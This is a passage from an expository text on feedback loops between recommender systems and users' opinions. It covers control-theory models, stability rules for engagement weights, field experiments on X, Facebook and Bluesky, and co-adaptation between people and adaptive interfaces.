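Control engineers have tried several of these corrections on mathematical models of recommenders. In most models, people click on content they agree with, content shifts their opinions, and the platform chooses what to show next based on the information it has about them. The models differ mainly in the platform's goal and how much information it has.

### One reader and a news aggregator

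Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled a reader who follows one contested issue. The reader's opinion lies between −1 and 1, and each article takes one side, −1 or 1. After every headline, the reader's opinion becomes

α × (initial opinion) + β × (current opinion) + γ × (side of the article)

where the three weights add up to 1. The reader clicks with probability (1 + opinion × side)/2, so someone at 0.6 clicks on 80 per cent of articles from their own side and 20 per cent of the others. The aggregator compares the click rates for the two sides and shows the side with the higher rate 95 per cent of the time.

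In this model, headlines shift readers' opinions whether or not they click, and headlines on both sides are equally persuasive. A reader's bias therefore directly affects only their clicks, and it can change their opinion only through the recommender.

With α = 0.15, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.15, a reader whose opinion starts at 0.3 would average 0.15 in the long run on a random feed. On the personalised feed, the average is 0.6 if the positive side stays ahead and −0.3 if the negative side does. Luck with the early clicks can decide which side stays ahead, so the same reader can end up for or against. Rossi and colleagues derived these averages by assuming that one side stays ahead, then ran 1,000 simulations for each starting opinion. The results split into two groups close to the predicted values. With these weights, both outcomes are possible for anyone who starts between −0.9 and 0.9. For people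 who hold on to their initial opinion more firmly (α = 0.2, γ = 0.1), the range narrows to −0.45 to 0.45.

Extreme opinions also produce more clicks. The reader at 0.6 clicks on 77 per cent of what the personalised feed shows, compared with 50 per cent on a random feed. Showing the less popular side more often reduces both the distortion of opinion and the extra clicks, but the extra clicks fall faster. For a reader who starts out neutral, halving the distortion removes three-quarters of the extra clicks. A platform that depends on clicks therefore has a strong reason not to show the less popular side more often.

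### What random items change

The toy feed from the first section, which always shows the extreme on the reader's side, is a simpler version of this loop that leaves out the pull of the reader's initial opinion. On its scale from 0 to 1, with α = 0.1 as before, a reader who starts at 0.55 reaches 0.84 after 10 items and 0.945 after 20.

Suppose 20 per cent of the items are random, with stances spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average item then has a stance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the reader's opinion settles around 0.9. In general, it settles around 1 minus half the random share, provided the reader stays on the same side of the middle. A reader at 0.55 has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing the middle on the first item. Once they are at 0.9, crossing takes at least six random items with stances near 0 in quick succession.

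De Pasquale and colleagues write that diversity weakens the reinforcing loop. It moves the two resting points closer together, from 0 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.9, but they merge only when every post is random. As the previous section showed, random posts can stabilise a feed whose content varies in proportion to the reader's deviation. This feed instead switches from one extreme to the other at 0.5. Randomness makes the switch smaller, but readers on either side of 0.5 still get content that pushes them apart.

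### A limit on the weight given to engagement

Instead of adding random items to a feed that maximises engagement, a designer can change what the feed maximises. This is the approach behind the design rule that Mariano and Frasca proved in March 2026. The rule is easiest to derive for one user and one topic. Let x be the user's opinion and u the stance of the recommendation, with zero as both the neutral point and the opinion the user would hold without the recommender. The platform tries to minimise

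(P + D)x² − E·x·u + X·u²

added up over time. P is the penalty on polarisation and D the penalty on moving the user away from where they would otherwise be. E is the weight on engagement, which is high when x and u are on the same side. X is the exposure penalty, which discourages strong or frequent recommendations. Completing the square gives

X(u − Ex/(2X))² + (P + D − E²/(4X))x²

The platform can always make the first term zero by recommending u = Ex/(2X). The cost that remains is a multiple of x². If the multiple is positive, extreme opinions are costly to the platform. If it is negative, they are profitable. The rule is therefore

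P + D > E²/(4X)

With P = 1, D = 1 and X = 0.5, E² must be less than 4, so the engagement weight E must stay below 2. When weights vary between users or topics, the general rule compares the smallest value of each penalty with the largest engagement weight, so a single badly chosen weight can violate it.

In the full model, people's friends, long-held beliefs and opinions on related topics also influence them. If the rule holds, there is exactly one best policy, and under it everyone's opinions converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point. This removes the bistability of the toy feed. The proof assumes that the platform knows everyone's opinions and the whole social network, that people respond linearly, and that the platform can recommend content of any strength. It also takes the weights as given, so someone still has to choose them.

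A design can satisfy the rule and still have very little margin. Suppose the user's opinion changes at the rate −x + (u − x), which means that it is drawn equally strongly to the neutral point and to the recommendation. Solving for the best policy with the same penalties shows that deviations shrink at the rate √(8 − 4E):

| Engagement weight E | Time for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
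| 1 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 |
| 1.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.9 | 1.10 |
| 1.99 | 3.47 |
| 2 | Never |

Without a recommender, the deviation would halve in 0.69 units of time. So for any weight between 1.75 and 2, the platform satisfies the rule, but people return to their own resting point more slowly than they would without it. A designer who wants to avoid this can set the limit at 1.75.

### Breaking the rule

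In this example, the platform has to recommend 2x to hold the user's opinion at x, and the running cost is (4 − 2E)x². With E = 2.5, the cost is −x², which keeps falling as the opinion becomes more extreme. No best policy exists, because the platform could improve on any policy by pushing the user's opinion further.

The rule is a sufficient condition for stability, so a platform that breaks it loses the guarantee but may still be stable. For instance, if the pull back to the neutral point were twice as strong, the loop would stay stable up to an engagement weight of about 2.17.

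A July 2026 sequel, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), describes five ways such designs can fail. In the most instructive example, ten users all influence one another and hold opinions on two topics. A best policy exists, but under it the average opinion on one topic grows without limit, while the differences between users' opinions settle down. A platform that measured polarisation only as disagreement between its users would not detect this growth.

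In another example, engagement exactly cancels the penalties, so the platform incurs no net penalty for any opinion, however extreme. The best policy then shows people content more than twice as extreme as their own views, and their opinions diverge. In a third example, the platform can get as close as it likes to the lowest possible net penalty but can't reach it. Each improvement makes the user's opinion return to neutral more slowly, and if it never returned, the net penalty would be higher again. In one of the other two failures, the best policy ignores an unstable topic. In the other, the standard method of calculating a policy has no solution.

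The sequel also adds a penalty, M, on recommending content far from the user's current opinion. The rule becomes

P + D + M > (E + 2M)²/(4(X + M))

With M = 1 and the other penalties unchanged, the limit on the engagement weight rises from 2 to 2.24. A runaway in this model requires content more extreme than the user, and the penalty on unfamiliar views discourages such content. This result is surprising because such a penalty seems likely to create an echo chamber.

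In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (September 2026) show how to build policies that obey the rule. They first find the best resting point, then the best way to return to it. The ideal policy may require the opinions of everyone on the network to choose one person's recommendation, so they also design policies that use only selected users' opinions. These policies perform somewhat worse, and the platform still has to measure the opinions they use.

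### A controller for exposure targets

A platform does know exactly what it has shown. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a proportional controller that uses this information to give each group of items, such as local news or a political viewpoint, a minimum amount of exposure. It works as follows:

1. Set the total exposure that each group should get over some period. An item near the top of a list counts for more than one near the bottom.
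2. Before each ranking, calculate how much exposure the group should have had by now if it accumulated at a constant rate.
3. Subtract the exposure it has actually had. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. Multiply this shortfall by a gain, K, and add the result to the relevance score of every item in the group.
5. Sort the items by their adjusted scores, show the list, and update the totals.

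Suppose a feed shows 100 stories one at a time, and 20 of them should be local news. Local stories have a relevance of 0.5 and sports stories 0.8, so a local story appears only when its boost exceeds 0.3. The boost is K times the shortfall in local stories, so with K = 0.1 the shortfall must exceed 3 stories. The first local story is therefore the 17th item, and another follows every five items. Local news ends up with 17 stories, 3 short of the target, an error typical of proportional control. With K = 1, it gets all 20.

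A very high K would also make the feed show a local story every fifth time, however dull the local news was that day. With a lower K, the controller can wait for better stories, because the target applies only to the total. If Monday's readers want local news anyway, local stories gain exposure without a boost and need less of one on Tuesday. A target over time therefore reduces the quality of the feed less than the same target imposed on every ranking.

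Engineers first proposed the controller as a rule of thumb, but De Pasquale and colleagues explain that it also follows from a standard method of online optimisation, which means improving decisions one at a time as data arrive. The platform wants the most relevant rankings that still meet the targets, so it gives each group's shortfall a weight. It then alternates between two steps. First, it adds the weights to the scores and sorts, which produces the ranking with the highest total of relevance and weights. Second, it raises a group's weight if the last ranking gave the group less than the constant rate, and lowers the weight if the ranking gave it more. If the platform also carries over any surplus, the weight always equals K times the accumulated shortfall, which is the boost in step 4.

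This derivation makes the controller easier to improve. A platform that expects heavy demand for political news before an election could replace the constant rate with a forecast. The derivation also shows that the controller can suffer from windup, because proportional control of total exposure is integral control of the rate. If there is no local news for a week, the shortfall keeps growing, and the next local stories then fill the feed.

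The choice of target matters as much as the controller. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 210 users and three creators, who tend to leave if their share of exposure falls below 10 per cent. One creator appeals mainly to a group of 10 users. If everyone sees their favourite content, this creator gets less than 5 per cent of the exposure and leaves, and the relevance of the best remaining content for those 10 users drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Guaranteeing every creator 10 per cent would prevent this but reduce total relevance by about 13 per cent, mostly because the feed would also have to promote another creator whose content hardly anyone wants. Guaranteeing 10 per cent to the niche creator alone would reduce total relevance by only 3 per cent. Guaranteeing exposure in proportion to relevance has much the same effect, because it gives the unwanted creator almost nothing. But if that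 creator were the only source of some viewpoint, a designer who cares about diversity of opinion might prefer to guarantee every creator 10 per cent despite the larger loss of relevance.

### Including the social network

The exposure controller regulates what people see, not how it affects them or their friends. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) presents a recommender that accounts for these effects using only click data. Its objective combines expected clicks with a penalty on opinions outside a moderate range. After each round, the recommender moves every user's recommended stance a small step in the direction that improves the objective.

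To find that direction, the recommender has to estimate both the immediate effect on clicks and the slower effect on opinions, including the opinions of people who never saw the item. Suppose two friends each give a weight of 0.2 to recommendations, 0.2 to outside influences and 0.6 to the average of their two opinions. Moving one friend's recommendations by 1 point moves that friend's long-run opinion by 0.35 points and the other's by 0.15. A recommender that ignored the effect on the other friend would miss 30 per cent of its total effect.

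The platform does not observe any of these quantities directly. The method uses machine learning to estimate opinions and clicking habits, and a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, to estimate how recommendations affect opinions. It also uses the measured results to estimate how a change in recommendations would alter the objective, without needing a formula for clicks.

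Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the combined system is stable around policies that no small change would improve, though a better policy may exist further away. In their simulations, taking the network into account reduced polarisation considerably while keeping engagement high. The proof assumes that opinions would settle by themselves if the recommendations stayed constant, so it doesn't cover a population that is already polarising on its own. The method also assumes that opinions settle before each adjustment. Since opinions may take weeks to respond and feeds update in seconds, a real platform would have to adjust the recommended stance much more slowly than it updates everything else.

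### Stable controllers that still radicalise

Stability proofs also exist for recommenders without safeguards. In *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) compare two controllers that only maximise engagement and give everyone the same recommendation, as a television channel does. One is model-free and recommends the users' current average opinion. The other uses model predictive control with perfect knowledge of how opinions spread. The researchers prove that both converge and that everyone's final opinion lies within the range of the initial ones.

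However, that range can include an extremist. In one example, five users have opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a sixth, whom the others ignore, never moves from 0. The average is 0.585, which is below the opinions of all five. Recommending it therefore pulls them towards the extremist, even though it looks moderate. As they move, the average falls, and the next recommendation pulls them further.

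The predictive controller draws users' opinions together because a group with similar opinions is easier to please with a single recommendation. It improved on the model-free controller's long-run engagement cost by 57 per cent and shifted opinions 25 per cent further on average. Its advantage was much smaller in 1,000 simulations of random networks with 20 users. The average shift in opinion was 0.5 per cent in the sparsest networks, but the largest shift was over 90 per cent with either controller.

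One of the paper's theorems gives the lowest and highest opinions a recommender could lead each user to hold in the long run, found by assuming the recommender always recommends 0 or always recommends 1. An auditor with a reasonable model of the network could use these limits to identify the most vulnerable users in advance.

### Forecasting the shift before deployment

The deviation penalty in Mariano and Frasca's rule requires knowing how people's opinions would change without the recommender. In their model, this can be calculated from known equations. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2022 method penalises shifts in users' preferences, tried to learn it from past data.

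The researchers trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences, and a fixed formula turns these into a predicted choice. When the prediction is wrong, training adjusts the estimate. To test a new recommender, the researchers ran it on a simulated user. The recommender picks items, the network and formula predict the user's choice, and that choice is added to the history before the next round. This forecasts how the user's preferences would change under a recommender that no real person has used.

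They then compare this forecast with one for a random feed. If the user chooses an item worth 8 under the preferences the recommender produced and 2 under the preferences they would otherwise have had, the choice adds 6 to the measured shift. By this metric, a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement scored 35 per cent worse than a short-sighted one that considered only the next choice. The short-sighted one scored 40 per cent worse than one with the penalty. Preventing a recommender from planning ahead therefore helps, but is not enough to stop it from shifting preferences.

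On simulated users, the forecasts were almost as accurate as those made with the true rules of behaviour. Real users would be harder to forecast, because the method assumes that the formula linking preferences to choices is roughly right. The method also needs data from a variety of earlier recommenders, since a new one may create user histories unlike any in the records.

### Theorems, simulations and deployment

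| Work | What it proves within its model | What it simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | Two possible average opinions, if one side stays ahead | One reader, 1,000 runs per starting opinion |
| Mariano and Frasca | A single best policy that is stable, if the rule holds | Small examples that break the rule |
| De Pasquale and colleagues | The exposure controller is a form of online optimisation | Toy populations of users and creators |
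| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Stability around locally best policies | Opinions on a social network |
| Sprenger and colleagues | Convergence, and limits on manipulation | 1,000 networks of 20 users |
| Carroll and colleagues | No stability theorem | Users with changing preferences |

None of these papers reports a deployment on a live platform. The theorems are correct for the equations they assume, but De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that there are few validated models of how real users change. The exposure controller is probably the closest to practical use, because it needs only relevance scores and a record of what the platform has shown, and it adds very little computation to each ranking. Only experiments on people can show whether more balanced exposure would change anyone's opinion.

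## What experiments on real feeds show

The recommender models in the previous section assume that each item moves its reader noticeably. In the toy feed, 30 items turn a nearly neutral reader into an extremist. People in one experiment on X, formerly Twitter, saw about 50 political posts a day, so at that rate they would all have become extremists within a day. Real posts clearly have a much weaker effect, and several large experiments give an idea of how weak.

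### Changing which side people see

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. They published the main results in 2023. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Another experiment, a fairly direct test of the echo-chamber idea, showed Facebook users less from like-minded sources. It also found no effect on polarisation, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

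Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, instead made recommendations more one-sided. They built a platform that looked like YouTube and ran three experiments with about 2,500 people each. Participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Two of every four recommendations agreed with the last video in the balanced version, and three of every four did in the slanted version. The rest opposed it. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

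The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer liberal videos. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, nearly all the effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05. A fourth experiment, which brought the total to 8,883 people, gave some participants a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos and again found no substantial effect. Liu and colleagues also found that extreme videos on the real YouTube led to slightly more moderate recommendations, so this part of the feedback loop worked against extremity, at least by the time of the study.

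This null result is weaker evidence against the toy feed than it seems. The slanted lists changed the mix of videos by at most 12 points. If each video moved its viewer a tenth of the way toward its own position, four choices would shift opinion by 0.12 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 0.04. The smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect was 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study, so they might barely have detected this shift. The researchers assigned moderates their first video at random, and its estimated effects were two or three times the smallest detectable size. Single videos can apparently shift opinion for a few minutes, but it is still unknown whether such shifts last and add up.

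### Changing how hostile the feed is

Reducing hostility has had a clearer effect than rebalancing the two sides. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility towards democracy or the other party. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. After three days with ordinary feeds, the extension reordered some people's feeds for a week.

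In a group of 727 people, those whose feeds pushed hostile posts down saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the controls. They ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 4.06. In the other group, of 529 people, the extension showed some participants 23 per cent more hostile posts, and their feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Anger and sadness changed by about 4 or 5 points out of 100 while people scrolled, but the survey afterwards found no detectable change.

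Hostile posts originally made up about 10.6 per cent of what people saw. Removing nearly all of them, about 9.7 percentage points of the feed, had roughly as large an effect as adding 2.4 points. Per post, adding hostility therefore looks about four times as powerful as removing it. The intervals around these estimates are too wide to trust that ratio, but a designer shouldn't assume that the response is linear.

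An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warns against generalising the size of these effects, because the experiment took place during a heated election campaign among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people saw either their normal feeds or feeds ordered by one of five alternative rankings. Some promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity and compassion, or appeal to both parties. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

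On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation (dislike of the other party relative to one's own) by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. In the United States it has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. Part of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as progress. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, news knowledge or well-being.

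### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the algorithm X itself was using in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately test the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

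Switching it on shifted an index of people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from about 20 to 25 per cent. Switching it off changed the index by only 0.017. The reported P value implies an interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal as large as the original shift. Neither switch detectably changed affective polarisation or party identification.

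Switching the algorithm off did not undo the effects of switching it on, but no group in the study switched it on and then off again. The two effects were measured in different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were, for instance, older and more educated. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, though they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain it.

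The researchers' preferred explanation lies in which accounts each person follows. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

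In control terms, the follow list is part of the system's state, and it preserves the algorithm's influence after the algorithm is switched off. If this explanation is right, the feed shows hysteresis, meaning that removing the cause doesn't restore the old state. A designer who responded to drift by turning personalisation down would then leave much of the drift in place. The designer would also have to change the list, for example by inviting users to review accounts they found through the algorithm, and acting before users followed those accounts would be easier. For the same reason, experiments that switch an algorithm off, like Meta's, couldn't rule out that it had an effect earlier.

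A very slow recovery would look much like hysteresis. If the effect faded by 2 per cent a week, only 13 per cent of it would be gone after seven weeks, which is too little for this study to detect. The difference matters to a designer because a slowly fading effect will go away on its own, while true hysteresis needs a separate intervention to reverse it.

The algorithm on X favoured conservative content for Democrats as well as for Republicans and Independents, and average opinion moved in one direction, mainly because Republicans and Independents changed. In the runaway in the opinion models, by contrast, readers on each side move towards their own extreme. The shift on X therefore looks more like the effect of a constant push, the d of the one-variable loop, than of a high gain. The follow list also adds a reinforcing link of unknown strength.

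### How the effects compare with the models

In the model by Rossi and colleagues, personalisation can shift a mildly opinionated reader by the equivalent of about 22 points on a 100-point scale. Where these experiments found any change on such a scale, it was between 1.5 and 5 points. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the model's feed shows one side 95 per cent of the time, while the experiments changed feeds much less.

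A small effect also doesn't prove that the loop gain is low, because these trials mainly measure how the feed affects people. In the experiment on hostile posts, removing 9.7 points of the feed warmed feelings by 2.1 degrees, or about 0.22 degrees per point. The loop gain also depends on how much of a deviation people keep and how strongly their feelings affect the feed in return.

Suppose people keep 84 per cent of a change in feeling each week, as they did with opinions in the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues. A deviation would then grow if each degree of coolness added more than 0.73 points of hostile posts to the feed. If people kept none of the change, the threshold would be 4.6 points. None of these experiments measured how readers' feelings affect the feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues,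 2025) found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostile posts compared with a chronological feed. This suggests that cooler feelings lead to more hostile posts, but it doesn't show how much the feed changes when one reader's feelings do.

The six-month trial gives a rough check on how much of an effect people keep from week to week. If they kept 84 per cent and the feed didn't change, an effect of 2.1 degrees in the first week would build up to about 13 degrees. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 1.5 degrees. The two trials aren't strictly comparable, because theirs used different rankings that worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. Still, a ninefold gap is hard to explain if small effects steadily accumulate. Most people's feelings about political parties seem to have a strong tendency to return to where they were.

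### Weak loops or collective ones

The simplest reading of these results is that the loop between a feed and its reader's political opinions is weak. Meta's changes had no detectable effect on those opinions, and six months of better ranking achieved about as much as one week. If the loop is weak, a controller that stabilises everyone's opinions would mostly be correcting noise, and designers should concentrate on hostile content and on the few people who may be unusually susceptible. Liu and colleagues say their averages can't rule out effects on such a group.

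The other reading is that these trials measure the direct effect of changing a person's feed but miss most of the feedback that comes through other people. Like the holdout groups discussed earlier, people in these trials have friends with ordinary feeds and a model retrained mostly on other people's data, and creators keep making whatever the normal ranking rewards. If the direct effect is d and the gain through other people is g, changing the whole platform would have an effect of d/(1 − g). With d = 1.5 degrees, that is 1.9 degrees if g is 0.2 and 7.5 if g is 0.8. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect for this reason, but their design could not estimate how much larger.

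A group can also change in a way that can't be seen in any one person's record. Suppose ten shoppers each buy nine packs of their own favourite tea and one of coffee, and a recommender then persuades them all to buy five of each. Every shopper now buys a more even mix, but coffee has risen from 10 to 50 per cent of sales.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated this effect with real purchases from Amazon and listening histories from Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders over two years, retrained them every month, and varied how often users accepted a recommendation. On the Amazon data, users who relied entirely on recommendations generally spread their purchases slightly more evenly than users who ignored them, but total sales became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient of sales, which is 0 when all products sell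 equally and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales, rose from 0.71 to 0.95. On the Last.fm data, relying on recommendations increased individual diversity much more than on Amazon, and collective diversity changed little.

Within each simulation, however, individual diversity fell month after month. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop between users and recommenders, but it also happened when users accepted no recommendations, because the simulated users choose mostly from things that they or everyone else already consume a lot. The result still matters for experiments, because a researcher who compared heavy and light users of recommendations could conclude that recommendations make people's choices more diverse, even while both groups' choices were narrowing.

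The evidence suggests that the feedback loop between a feed and one person's political feelings is weak. It doesn't yet show whether the loop is also weak for collective effects, because hardly anyone has run an experiment that could test this.

That experiment would randomise whole communities, such as countries or language groups, and give each its own retrained model. A tenth of users would get the new ranking in some communities, and nine-tenths in others. If untreated users changed more in communities where most people had the new ranking, the difference would be the collective effect. Comparing this trial with one on isolated individuals would also give the gain, g. If a change narrows the partisan gap by 1.5 degrees when isolated individuals get it and by 3 when everyone does, then 1/(1 − g) is 2, and g is 0.5. The study should run for at least a year, then switch some communities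 back to see whether they recover.

Randomizing whole communities would be expensive because people in the same community resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. With 1,000 participants per community and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, detecting an effect of a given size takes about eleven times as many people as in a trial that randomizes individuals. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes smaller interactive experiments, with hundreds of people, in which the rankings change in response to what participants do. These experiments close the feedback loop, but over a much shorter time than a society takes to change.

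### Which changes helped, and what they cost

Some changes to ranking have already reduced harm, or at least exposure to harmful content. In another trial, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment with more diverse feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network whose users lean left.

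| Change | Effect on the harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Push hostile political posts down (X) | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer | No significant change in time, likes or reshares in the 2024 version of the study |
| Promote bridging posts and demote toxic ones (Facebook, Reddit, X) | Affective polarisation down 0.042 standard deviations | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |
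| Add credible news (Facebook, Reddit, X) | Affective polarisation down 0.044 standard deviations | The same pattern, and users reported worse experiences |
| Hide toxic posts (Facebook, Twitter, YouTube) | Less exposure to toxicity | Less time spent and fewer advertisements seen |
| Diversify the feed (Bluesky) | Less exposure to toxicity | Users enjoyed the platform as much as before |
| Chronological feed (Facebook, Instagram) | No detectable effect on polarisation | Lower engagement |

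The first row may be too favourable. The Decoder, covering the version in *Science*, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X.

Averaged over all five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The increase on X suggests that its normal ranking wasn't the best one for keeping people on the site, so a platform can't assume that every improvement will reduce engagement. But an advertising business might still object to losing 22 seconds a day from each user, and the gain is small. Bridging posts alone did not significantly reduce polarisation, but the version that also demoted toxic posts did, and users did not rate their experience significantly worse. Of the changes tested so far, that version is probably the one most worth trying on a whole platform.

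## Adaptive interfaces: two learners adjusting to each other

People have to learn an interface, such as a phone keyboard or the controls of a prosthetic hand, whereas they rarely set out to learn how a news feed works. They practise with the interface until they can use it without thinking. If the interface also learns, each side keeps adapting to changes in the other. As Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden explain in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*, when a single learner improves step by step and then settles, no small change would improve its choice. This isn't guaranteed for two learners whose results depend on each other, even if they settle.

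### Pilots and keyboards

Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft's responses, so each correction helps cause the next swing. In a report for NASA, McRuer (1995) lists the aircraft's own dynamics among the key factors in severe cases, which is a good reason not to blame the pilot alone.

The same engineer's crossover model, from the 1960s, describes how pilots adapt. They work the controls harder in a sluggish aircraft and more gently in a responsive one, so the combined behaviour of pilot and aircraft stays much the same. The error shrinks at a rate proportional to its size a moment earlier. The constant of proportionality is the correction rate, and control is stable if this rate multiplied by the delay is below about 1.57. If a pilot has learned to correct at a rate of 4.5 per second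 with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the product is 1.35 and the flight is steady. If new flight software adds 0.1 seconds of delay and the pilot keeps correcting at the same rate, the product rises to 1.8 and the aircraft oscillates.

The pilot then adapts again, but not always helpfully. According to the National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), pilots in the simplest cases first respond to the error they see, but may start moving the controls in time with the oscillation once it has fully developed.

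Designers of adaptive software called their version of the problem "hunting". Benyon and Murray's *Applying user modelling to human-computer interaction design* traces it to work from the 1980s. The paper describes software that changes to suit its user just as the user has got used to the previous version, so the user has to start learning again.

Suppose a phone keyboard moves a key towards where the user's thumb lands, while the user learns to land nearer the key. In each round, the keyboard closes a fraction *a* of the gap and the user closes a fraction *b*, so the new gap is 1 − *a* − *b* times the old one. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the key and the thumb swap places every round, forever. A feed's ranking and its stored user profile can overcorrect together in a similar way.

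With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the interface and the user meet after one round, close to where the user's thumb started. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, they also meet after one round, but the user has done nearly all the adapting. Both loops are as stable as possible, but in each, the side that adapts faster moves further.

### A game with two costs

In the keyboard example, both sides have the same goal, which is to close the gap. In other systems, the goals often differ, for instance when a user wants to finish a task quickly but the software's objective rewards time spent. Game theory models this by giving each side a cost function that depends on both sides' actions. Each side adjusts its action to lower its own cost.

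A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions where neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own action. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses its action knowing that the follower will respond with whatever is best for the follower.

People can settle into a Nash equilibrium that is bad for all of them. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, gave pairs of people movement tasks modelled on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own interest both do worse than if they had cooperated. The pairs mostly settled on Nash solutions. People who played both roles themselves, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions.

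Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested what happens when one player is a machine. They recruited 20 people online for each of three experiments. Participants moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The cursor's position was the person's action, h, and the bar's height represented the person's cost, which also depended on a hidden machine action, m. The two costs were:

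person: ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine: ½m² + h² − hm

For any h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. For any m, the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the person leads, they can count on the machine to copy them. Putting m = h into the person's cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. These formulas also give the cost of each outcome:

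| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### Why the adaptation rate changes the outcome

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly moved m a fraction α of the way towards h. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values of α, from 0, where the machine stayed at −0.2, to 1, where it copied the person immediately. People's typical actions were close to the Nash equilibrium when α was 0 and close to the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium when α was 1. According to the formulas, moving from the first equilibrium to the second lowers the person's cost by 44 per cent and leaves the machine's unchanged.

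This is because people learn by trying things. Suppose someone at the Nash equilibrium moves the cursor from −0.2 to −0.1. If the machine hasn't reacted yet, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, and they move back. If the machine copies them at once, their cost falls to 0.116, and they keep going. With a slow machine, the person moves back before seeing its response, so they never discover that they could lead.

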